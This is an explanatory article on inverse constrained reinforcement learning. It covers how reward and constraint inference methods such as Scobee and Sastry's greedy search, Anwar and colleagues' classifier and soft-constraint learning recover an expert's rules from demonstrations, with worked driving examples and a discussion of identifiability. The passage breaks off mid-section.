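# Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Known and Unknown Rewards

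## Constrained decision problems and learning from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the rules an expert follows from recordings of the expert's behaviour. These methods are useful when people follow rules that nobody has managed to write down. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver merging onto a highway. The driver can leave a smaller gap to the next car in slow, dense traffic but needs a larger one at speed in bad weather, which a programmer would struggle to express as a formula beforehand. The survey lists autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics as applications.

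In 1964 Kalman asked which objective a given control law optimises, and in 2000 Ng and Russell applied the question to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Their approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), looks for a reward that explains what an expert does. Scobee and Sastry (2019), who recount this history in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a reward alone is often a clumsy explanation. They held that much expert behaviour can be explained by a simple reward plus some things that the expert must not do.

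### States, rewards and features

IRL and ICRL both model behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For a car, the state might include its position and speed, and the action might be how hard to accelerate. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory.

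The agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and it tries to maximise the sum of these rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow γ = 1 only for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. Since the policy and the environment may both be random, an optimal policy maximises the expected total, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

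Large problems have too many states and actions for anyone to set each reward individually, so many methods build the reward from features, which are measurable properties φ(s, a) of a state and action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described taxi routes through Pittsburgh with 22 such features, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of its features, E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = θ·φ, then the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of the feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward for any weights θ. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) built on this fact by having the learner match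 the expert's feature expectations, which lets it do as well as the expert without finding the expert's weights.

### Hard and soft constraints

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number to each state and action, a cost c(s, a) of zero or more. The agent now has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε,

where the threshold ε caps the expected total cost. A problem may have several costs, each with its own threshold, but one is enough to show how everything works. Only the size of c relative to ε matters. Doubling both leaves exactly the same policies permitted, which is why Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, fix the threshold in advance and learn the cost alone.

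How strict the constraint is depends on ε. If ε equals the lowest total cost that any trajectory can have, usually zero, the constraint is hard. Costs cannot be negative, so their average can be zero only if every trajectory that might occur has zero cost. For example, the rule that a car must never hit a pedestrian is a hard constraint. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, such a rule amounts to a list of forbidden state-action pairs, and Scobee and Sastry impose it by deleting the forbidden actions from each state. If a state has no actions left, any action that leads there for certain must also be deleted, and the process repeats for earlier states.

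When ε is above the minimum, the constraint is soft, so single trajectories may exceed it as long as the average does not. Gaurav and colleagues illustrate the difference between soft and hard constraints with a limit of 3 units of energy. Suppose a car makes three trips that use 2, 2 and 5 units. The trips satisfy a soft limit on energy per trip because they average 3 units, but the third trip would violate a hard limit. Soft constraints suit environments with random outcomes, where, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

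### The multiplier as a price

A standard device of optimisation turns a CMDP back into an ordinary MDP. Instead of capping the cost, one charges for it, at a price of λ ≥ 0 per unit. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, and the agent then maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − λ (E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] − ε).

The term λε is the same for every policy, so the agent is in effect maximising the expected total of r − λc without a constraint.

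An invented driver has a soft limit of 3 units of energy per trip and a choice of two roads. The motorway earns a reward of 7 and uses 4 units, while the back road earns 3 and uses 2. The driver does best by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which uses 3 units and earns 5 on average. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty of λ per unit of energy. At λ = 1, the motorway scores 7 − 4 = 3 and the back road 3 − 2 = 1, so the driver always takes the motorway and exceeds the original limit. At λ = 3, the scores are −5 and −3, so the driver always takes the back road and misses reward that the limit would have allowed. The correct penalty is λ = 2, where both roads score −1.

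λ measures how much more reward the agent could earn, per unit, if the threshold were slightly looser. If the driver's limit rises from 3 to 3.1, the share of motorway trips can rise from 50 to 55 per cent. The average reward then rises from 5 to 5.2, a gain of 2 per unit of extra energy. If λ is zero, the limit does not reduce the reward the agent can earn.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that, at the right λ, the charged problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. In the driver's case, adding λε = 6 to the score of −1 gives the constrained problem's value of 5. The result holds for the standard CMDP, but *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong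 Duality* (2025) shows that it can fail when the agent has to allow for uncertainty about the environment's dynamics.

Policies with equal value can still behave differently. At λ = 2 the two roads tie, so a driver who maximises the penalised reward r − λc may toss the coin, but may also take the motorway every time and break the limit. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best constrained policies always maximise the penalised reward, but that other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and wants to spend as much time as possible outside them. With any pair of multipliers except one, the agent spends too little time in at least one region. With that exact pair, every policy ties, including those that break the constraints. The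 general reason, given in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), is that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas in a CMDP every such policy may be worse than one that does.

### Two inverse problems

In the problems above, the reward and cost are known and the policy must be found. Inverse methods start from demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded from an expert that the learner assumes is optimal or near-optimal.

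An IRL method takes demonstrations and the environment without its reward, and returns a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is close to optimal. Abbeel and Ng had driving in mind, where it is hard to specify exactly how a driver trades off one aim against another. An ICRL method takes demonstrations, the environment and usually the reward, and returns a constraint, either as a set of forbidden state-action pairs or as a cost function. The reward that the learner assumes the expert was maximising is called the nominal reward, and it can be as simple as reaching the goal in the least time.

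| Problem | Given | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Environment, reward | Policy |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Environment, reward, cost and threshold | Policy |
| IRL | Environment, demonstrations | Reward |
| Constrained IRL | Environment, demonstrations, constraint | Reward |
| ICRL | Environment, demonstrations, usually the reward | Constraint |

Constrained IRL is easy to confuse with ICRL, but in constrained IRL the constraint is known and the reward is unknown. Several authors, including Gaurav and colleagues, call ICRL with a known reward "inverse constraint learning". *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses this term to contrast the problem with IRL.

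One can check a solution to an inverse problem by solving the forward problem with it. For ICRL, one runs constrained reinforcement learning with the nominal reward and the learned constraint, then checks whether the resulting policy behaves like the expert. More than one reward or constraint can pass this check.

### The maximum-entropy model

To learn from an expert's choices, a method needs some account of how reward turns into behaviour. Perfect optimality is a poor account of people, since a single slip by the expert would count as proof against the true reward. Ziebart and colleagues proposed the maximum-entropy model, in which better trajectories are more probable and worse ones remain possible. Scobee and Sastry adapted it to constraints. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, a permitted trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) has probability

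P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all permitted trajectories τ′.

A forbidden trajectory has probability zero. Permitted trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72. The normalising sum Z, also known as the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z includes only permitted trajectories, so forbidding another one reduces Z and increases the probability of every remaining trajectory by the same factor.

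Some versions multiply R(τ) by a number β for how reliably the agent pursues reward. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry leave β out, so the scale of the reward determines this reliability instead, and doubling every reward describes a more consistent agent.

The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce an expert's feature expectations, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, or the most even spread, to avoid attributing to the expert any preference that the features do not require. They contrast it with a model that assigns probabilities one action at a time. If three paths are equally good and two of them share their first step, that model gives those two 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent, while the maximum-entropy model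 gives each path a third. The motorway and the back road are likewise tied at a penalty of 2 per unit of energy, so the maximum-entropy model has the driver take each road half the time, which is exactly what the limit allows.

To test the model, they collected GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted it to a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route and 77.7 per cent for the best competing IRL model. Constraint inference relies on a different strength of the model, which assigns an explicit probability to every whole trajectory.

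In environments with random outcomes, the entropy of whole trajectories includes the environment's randomness. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising it biases the agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Maximising causal entropy avoids this bias because it counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. In deterministic environments, the two entropies are equal.

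### Three routes to a goal

In an invented example, three routes, A, B and C, lead a driver to the same goal. Each route is a single trajectory, and outcomes are deterministic. An observer who knows the map assigns the routes total rewards of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, called the nominal reward. The observer also has a log of the driver's trips, which contains only B and C, in the ratio 73 to 27.

| Route | Total nominal reward | Share of demonstrations |
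|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0% |
| B | 2 | 73% |
| C | 1 | 27% |

The driver never takes route A, even though it has the highest reward. A rule may forbid A, in which case no reward would change the driver's choice. Or the driver may be free to take A but dislike something about it that the observer's reward function omits, in which case the driver would take A if the reward were high enough.

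## How constraints are inferred when the reward is known

Suppose the observer in the three-route example trusts the nominal reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, an unconstrained driver would take route A on about two trips in three, so its absence from the log needs an explanation. Scobee and Sastry's method infers constraints from such absences. It holds the reward fixed and searches for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable.

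### The likelihood of a constraint

Let C be a set of forbidden state-action pairs, and let D be a set of N demonstrations, τ₁ to τ_N. The observer wants the most probable C given D. If every candidate set is equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule makes P(C | D) proportional to P(D | C), so the observer can maximise P(D | C) instead. This second probability is called the likelihood. For independent demonstrations, it is the product of their probabilities under the maximum-entropy model:

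P(D | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ.

Z(C) is the normalising sum of exp(R) over the trajectories that C permits. The formula applies only if C permits every demonstration; otherwise, the likelihood is zero.

With the reward fixed, the numerator is the same for every C that permits the demonstrations, so the only way to increase the likelihood is to shrink Z(C). Forbidding a trajectory removes its exp(R) from the sum, so forbidding a high-reward trajectory increases the likelihood far more than forbidding a low-reward one. The best constraint therefore forbids the trajectories that an unconstrained expert would most likely have taken, while permitting every demonstration. If the learner could also change the reward, the numerator would change too, and minimizing Z(C) alone would not be enough to maximize the likelihood.

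In the three-route example, Z is 30.19 with no rule and 10.11 if a rule forbids A.

| Route | exp(R) | Predicted share, no rule | Predicted share, A forbidden | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.086 | 66.5% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 7.389 | 24.5% | 73.1% | 73% |
| C | 2.718 | 9.0% | 26.9% | 27% |

Forbidding A multiplies the probability of each recorded trip by 30.19/10.11, or about 2.99, which raises its log-likelihood by about 1.09. These factors multiply across trips, so a log of ten trips is about 57,000 times more probable with the rule than without it. The observer cannot forbid B or C, because both appear in the log.

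A single recorded trip along A would reduce the likelihood of the rule to zero, no matter how many other trips avoided A. Scobee and Sastry list this as a drawback, because someone must first remove every demonstration in which the expert broke the rule.

### The greedy search

If C can be any set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is always highest when C forbids everything that the expert did not do. On a real map, this would forbid every street that the driver happened not to use. One remedy is to choose from a short library of plausible constraints, and another is to penalise large sets. Scobee and Sastry instead start from an empty set and add one small constraint at a time, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

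1. Work out how the expert would behave under the nominal reward and the constraints found so far. This step uses the reward directly.
2. For each candidate constraint, calculate the share of predicted trajectories that would break it at least once. The reward enters through the predictions from step 1.
3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks. This step does not use the reward.
4. Pick the remaining candidate with the largest share. The reward determines the ranking.
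5. Calculate how much closer this candidate would bring the predictions to the demonstrations. If the improvement is no larger than a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, add the candidate and return to step 1. The reward determines the size of the improvement.

Without a reward, the observer could still carry out step 3 and so learn what the expert is allowed to do, but would have no reason to think anything else was forbidden.

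Step 5 measures the gap between predictions and demonstrations with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In a deterministic environment, the drop in this divergence equals the rise in log-likelihood per demonstration, so forbidding A lowers it by 1.09. Suppose the map also had a fourth route, D, which was unused and had a reward of −2. Once A is forbidden, forbidding D would lower the divergence by only about 0.013, because the driver would hardly ever have taken D anyway. With a threshold of 0.1, the method would accept the rule against A and reject the rule against D.

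Finding the best combination of several constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which has no known fast exact solution. The greedy search is fast but may miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that n constraints chosen greedily eliminate at least 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ of the probability that the best n could eliminate. This bound is 75 per cent for two constraints and never falls below 63 per cent.

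They tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and the reward is minus the distance travelled. The true environment also had constraints on states, actions and features, which the algorithm was not given. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, it recovered constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make.

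Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten independent sets of demonstrations for each setting. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations both led to more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions fitted the demonstrations closely even though many of the inferred constraints were wrong. The test also favoured the algorithm, because the demonstrations came from the same maximum-entropy model and reward that it assumed.

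### Learned constraints in continuous spaces

The greedy search has to list every candidate, which is impossible when states and actions are continuous, as they are for a robot's joints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network. Their network is a classifier ζ(s, a) with outputs between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean that a state-action pair is permitted and values near 0 mean that it is forbidden. The feasibility of a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the values at its steps. The log-likelihood per demonstration becomes

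L = average over demonstrations of [R(τ) + ln ζ(τ)] − ln ∫ exp(R(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ.

The integral is Z again, with each trajectory counted in proportion to its feasibility. To improve the classifier, the learner needs the gradient of L with respect to the network's parameters. The R(τ) in the first term does not depend on those parameters, so its gradient is zero. Differentiating ln Z gives an average of ∇ ln ζ(τ) in which each trajectory has weight exp(R(τ)) ζ(τ)/Z. This weight is exactly the trajectory's probability under the maximum-entropy policy for the current constraint. The result is

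∇L = (average of ∇ ln ζ(τ) over demonstrations) − (average of ∇ ln ζ(τ) over the learner's own trajectories).

The learner can estimate both averages from samples, without a formula for the environment's dynamics. The reward now affects these estimates only through the policy that generates the second set of samples.

Suppose the classifier has one adjustable value for each of the three routes, and all three start close to 1. The gradient with respect to each ln ζ is then the expert's share of trips minus the learner's share. For A it is 0 − 0.665 = −0.665, while for B and C it is about +0.485 and +0.18. Training therefore reduces the feasibility of A and keeps the values for B and C near 1. As the learner takes A less often, its shares approach the expert's and the gradient shrinks to zero.

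A flexible network can also forbid everything outside the demonstrations, just as an unrestricted set C could. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues subtract δ|1 − ζ(τ)| from the objective for each demonstrated and sampled trajectory, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. This sparsity term pushes the classifier towards 1 unless the evidence for a constraint is strong enough. It serves the same purpose as the stopping threshold in the greedy search.

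Training a new policy after every change to the classifier would be slow, so the method reuses trajectories from an earlier policy. It weights each step by the ratio of the new classifier value to the old one, and it trains a new policy once the earlier one differs too much from the one the current classifier would produce. When Anwar and colleagues removed either the weights or the limit on this difference, performance on a simulated robot got worse.

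Their main experiment used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah (18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions) and Ant (113 and 8). Both earned reward for distance covered in any direction, and both move backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint forbade every position more than 3 units behind the origin. The researchers gave the method 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each for HalfCheetah and 45 of 500 steps each for Ant, and repeated training with 10 random seeds. The method matched the expert's performance on both robots, as did a baseline adapted from imitation learning, which trains a policy to produce behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the expert's.

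The two methods differed when Anwar and colleagues moved the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, an Ant with two legs disabled and a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Only the constraints from their own method let the new robots match an expert. With the baseline's constraints, the robots committed no violations but earned less than a robot that ignored the constraint and had its episodes cut short at the first violation. The baseline had evidently forbidden far too much. However, the hidden rule was simple, with a single straight boundary.

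Both the greedy search and the classifier rely on a trajectory probability that is exact only in deterministic environments. Liu and colleagues list several later methods for stochastic environments, including a 2021 method by McPherson and colleagues that uses causal entropy.

### Three nested problems

To generate the learner's trajectories, Anwar and colleagues have to solve a constrained problem for each new version of the classifier. They treat 1 − ζ as a cost and find a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, which adds a third quantity to adjust alongside the cost and the policy. Write J_r(π) and J_c(π) for a policy's expected total reward and cost, H(π) for its entropy, and π_E for the expert's policy. The general problem is then

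min over c, min over λ ≥ 0, max over π of J_r(π) + H(π)/β − λ(J_c(π) − ε), subject to J_c(π_E) ≤ ε.

The innermost level trains the policy π to maximise the penalised reward r − λc, plus a bonus for randomness. The middle level raises λ when the policy's cost exceeds the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below the threshold. The outer level adjusts the cost c to minimise the reward the learner can earn, while keeping the expert's cost within the threshold. The outer level still needs something like a sparsity term, since otherwise it could assign a high cost to everything the expert did not do.

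The three-route example fits this form with β = 1. In a deterministic environment, the highest value of J_r(π) + H(π) that any permitted policy can reach is ln Z, so shrinking Z is the same as reducing what the learner can achieve. Forbidding A lowers this maximum from ln 30.19 = 3.41 to ln 10.11 = 2.31, and the decrease equals the earlier improvement of 1.09.

Methods handle each level differently. Scobee and Sastry need no multiplier because they delete the forbidden actions. Anwar and colleagues adjust the multiplier λ by gradient steps. Their proof that this reproduces the maximum-entropy model lets λ grow without limit for forbidden trajectories, because no finite penalty reduces a trajectory's probability to zero. In their experiments they set the entropy weight 1/β to zero, so the training objective gave the policy no bonus for randomness, although their derivation of the gradient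 assumes such a bonus. Liu and colleagues describe alternating between updating the constraint and retraining the policy as the usual pattern of ICRL. The alternation continues until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

### Soft constraints

A classifier of permitted and forbidden pairs cannot express the driver's energy limit from the earlier example, since the driver may take the motorway as long as the average stays at 3 units. Gaurav and colleagues introduced a method for such limits. They fix the threshold ε, start with an arbitrary cost function and alternate between two steps:

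- **Policy optimisation.** Find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost at or below ε, and add it to a growing collection.
- **Constraint adjustment.** Change the cost function to make the cheapest policy in the collection as costly as possible, while keeping the expert's expected cost at or below ε.

Suppose an observer knows that the motorway pays a reward of 7 and the back road 3, and sees the driver take each on half of all trips. The observer fixes the threshold at 3 but does not know how much energy either road uses. With no cost, the best policy always takes the motorway. The observer therefore makes the motorway as costly as possible while keeping the driver's average cost at 3, which gives costs of 6 for the motorway and 0 for the back road. The best permitted policy then takes the motorway half the time, as the driver does. The method has recovered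 the behaviour in one round, but the true costs were 4 and 2. Both cost functions explain the driver's choices equally well, with a multiplier of 2/3 for the inferred costs and 2 for the true ones.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy equivalent to the expert's if no other policy earns exactly the same expected reward as the expert. The proof does not cover the version they ran. Finding the lowest-cost policy in a large collection is difficult, so they raise the average cost of a weighted mixture of past policies, giving more weight to those that least resemble the expert. They also avoid the multiplier, because it oscillated when they tried it for the constraint-adjustment step. To optimise the policy, their algorithm first changes it until its cost is within the threshold, then improves its reward, and repeats.

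The experiments compare the method with Anwar and colleagues' classifier and an imitation baseline on two 7-by-7 grids and two versions of CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The table gives the mean squared error between the true and learned constraints, averaged over five random seeds.

| Environment | Soft-constraint method | Hard-constraint classifier | Imitation baseline |
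|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The soft-constraint method had the lowest error in every environment, although it should take longer to train because it solves many constrained problems one after another. Gaurav and colleagues mostly kept the classifier's published settings and concede that it may need more careful tuning for each constraint. They also tried all three methods on recordings of German highway traffic. Their soft-constraint method assigned a high cost to fewer of the speeds and gaps that real drivers had used than the other two methods did. This is encouraging, but the recordings include no true constraint to check the results against.

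### What "known" means

The learner must know the reward for every state and action it might try, including those the expert avoided. Reward that the expert could have earned but didn't is the evidence for a constraint, and the learner cannot tell from demonstrations alone how large that reward was. Scobee and Sastry also need the environment's transition probabilities, while Anwar and colleagues need only a simulator.

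Maximum-entropy methods also need the right scale of reward relative to the expert's randomness. If every reward in the three-route example is twice as large, the model predicts that a driver who is free to choose would take A on 87 per cent of trips. Forbidding A then raises the log-likelihood per demonstration by 2.02 instead of 1.09. If every reward is half as large, the gain is only 0.71. The strength of the evidence that the same demonstrations provide for the rule therefore depends heavily on the reward scale, which nobody observed directly. Adding a constant to the total reward of every trajectory has no effect, because it cancels between the numerator and Z, but adding a constant at every step matters if trajectories differ in length.

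The scale of the reward doesn't matter in Gaurav and colleagues' method, because their learner simply maximises reward and doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But this requires them to treat the expert as optimal. If the demonstrations are imperfect, they expect the method to learn a different constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal.

Often the threshold ε is also fixed beforehand. If a classifier cannot output exact zeros, a hard constraint needs a very small threshold instead of zero. Fixing ε for a soft constraint loses no generality if the cost function can take any value, but Gaurav and colleagues use a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. On a single-step task, the cost from such a network could never reach a threshold of 3, so no policy would violate the learned constraint.

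A known reward can be one learned from data before the search for constraints begins. Scobee and Sastry distinguish simple generic rewards from rewards learned by IRL before the constraint appeared. They tested their method with a learned reward, using the recorded paths of 16 volunteers who walked across a room. They first learned the reward from walks through the empty room, then held it fixed and searched for constraints in walks around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle near the centre of the room. It marked only some of the blocked cells, which was enough to make paths through the obstacle improbable, but it also inferred three constraints that did not exist. Because the method cannot revise the reward once the search begins, mistakes in the reward can cause mistakes in the inferred constraints.

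### The assumption in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods represent and enforce constraints in new ways, but many still take the task as given. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes ICRL as a setting with a known reward and replaces that reward with a known reference controller, which steers toward the goal without accounting for safety. The method learns a barrier function, a function of the state whose value must stay at or above zero. A safety filter then changes the reference controller's commands as little as possible to keep that value from falling below zero.

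The method learns what is unsafe by training a constraint function to separate the expert's states from those that the filtered controller visits. It then uses this function to label new trajectories as safe or unsafe, and trains the barrier function on those labels. On a simulated car that had to drive around a square obstacle, the learned filter had a collision rate of 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a filter trained on the true safety labels. On a simulated quadrotor, the rates were 17.1 and 1.5 per cent. The researchers generated the demonstrations by adding safety filters to their own reference controllers, so the known part of the task was correct by design. They note that if an expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, the method will treat some safe states as unsafe.

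Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also assume that the learner can observe the task reward but not the costs. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and never produces an explicit constraint. The learner receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The algorithm also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state above the closest demonstrated one, so that a large reward is less likely to lead it into unfamiliar states.

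SafeQIL is designed to address two weaknesses of classifiers that judge whole trajectories. These classifiers multiply the feasibility ratings of the individual steps, so small reductions accumulate. For example, 200 steps rated at 0.99 each give a trajectory feasibility of only 0.13. A high reward can also outweigh a low feasibility rating. In the maximum-entropy model, a step rated at 0.5 halves a trajectory's weight, but an extra reward of ln 2, about 0.69, restores it.

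Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the algorithm on four simulated navigation and pushing tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. They also retested Anwar and colleagues' method, once with its own best settings and once with settings from a later method. Each cell gives the cost per episode, with the reward in brackets, both averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | No constraint | Hard-constraint classifier, own settings | Hard-constraint classifier, borrowed settings | SafeQIL |
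|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goal | 49.2 (27.5) | 62.6 (23.2) | 42.8 (−0.5) | 34.2 (5.3) |
| Point robot, circle | 392.2 (58.8) | 177.9 (28.4) | 34.1 (8.2) | 29.3 (27.1) |
| Car, press buttons | 299.3 (19.5) | 222.0 (0.3) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 70.1 (−3.8) |
| Car, push object | 245.4 (1.5) | 203.1 (0.0) | 178.8 (1.2) | 57.2 (−0.6) |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the older classifier on every task, but it lost much of the reward, and its results on the button task varied widely between seeds. On the circle task, a 2023 method that learns a probability distribution over constraints did better still, with a cost of 5.5 and a reward of 26.3. None of the methods matched the human demonstrators, who had zero cost on all four tasks, even though SafeQIL and the older classifier had access to the true task reward.

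## Why the reward is usually assumed known

An ICRL method could in principle recover both the reward and the constraint from the same demonstrations. Most methods don't try because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many combinations of a reward and a constraint account for the same behaviour equally well. Researchers therefore treat the reward as observable and look only for the constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes this assumption in its definition of ICRL as learning the constraints of a problem whose reward is already available.

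The argument for doing so concerns identifiability, which is the extent to which demonstrations single out one reward or constraint among the candidates. It has three steps:

1. Demonstrations in one environment reveal at most the penalised reward r − λc, and even that only up to changes that leave behaviour the same.
2. They therefore do not reveal how to divide r − λc between a reward and a constraint.
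3. Fixing the reward r fixes the division.

The first two steps are sound. The third is true under ideal conditions, but real demonstrations leave several things undetermined even when the reward is known.

### What demonstrations reveal

A constrained agent's best policy also maximises the penalised reward r − λc, although other policies may tie with it, as in the motorway and back-road example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these ties disappear if the agent also receives a bonus for entropy, as it does in the maximum-entropy model. The constrained problem then has a single best policy, which is also the single best policy for r − λc with no constraint. Someone who sees only the behaviour therefore cannot tell whether the agent is obeying a limit or has a different reward.

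In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, a₁ and a₂, with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a constraint, it would choose a₂ 88 per cent of the time. A constraint limits a₂ to 75 per cent, and the agent chooses it exactly that often. The multiplier is about 0.90, so the penalised rewards are 0 and 1.10. An unconstrained agent with these rewards would also choose a₂ 75 per cent of the time, because e^1.10 is about 3.

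Behaviour does not fully determine even the penalised reward, because some changes to a reward never affect behaviour. The best known is potential shaping, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced as a safe way to give a learning agent extra hints. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to a next state s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever a trajectory ends, the total reward of every trajectory from the same starting state changes by −Φ(start), so their ranking stays the same.

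Suppose a driver passes through a town on the way to a goal. The town has a potential of 5, every other place has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The reward for arriving in the town on the first step rises by 4.5. The reward for leaving it on the second step falls by 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The total discounted reward is unchanged, but anyone who read the new reward literally would conclude that the driver likes arriving in the town and dislikes leaving it.

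According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, only potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are certain to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. Other changes may preserve it in a particular environment. For example, if an action has two possible outcomes, one can raise the reward for the first and lower the reward for the second so that the action's average reward stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such changes and shows which of them matter for different kinds of data.

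For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, the remaining ambiguity is easy to count. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an environment with n states and k actions, which has nk rewards. In each state, the probabilities of the k actions must add up to 1, so a fully known policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. On a grid with 36 cells and 4 actions, for example, the policy supplies 108 of the 144 numbers needed. They prove that one can choose any value v(s) for each state and obtain exactly one reward that fits the policy:

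r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The last two terms are a potential-shaping change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains why such a change cannot be detected from the expert's behavior: it shifts every action's score in a state by the same amount, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can also take any value in states the expert never reaches.

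If the expert always takes the best action instead of following the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrations provide even less information. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward then explains any behaviour, and so does a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else.

The restriction to one environment also matters, because Cao and colleagues can recover a reward up to a constant if the expert pursues it under two different discount factors or in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. Their result does not apply directly to a constrained expert, because λ usually changes with the environment, so r − λc does too. Some later methods do use varied tasks to separate r from λc.

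### Dividing the penalised reward

Suppose an observer knows r − λc exactly. Take any function g of the state and action for which c + g is never negative. Replace the reward r with r + λg and the cost c with c + g. The penalised reward does not change, because

(r + λg) − λ(c + g) = r − λc.

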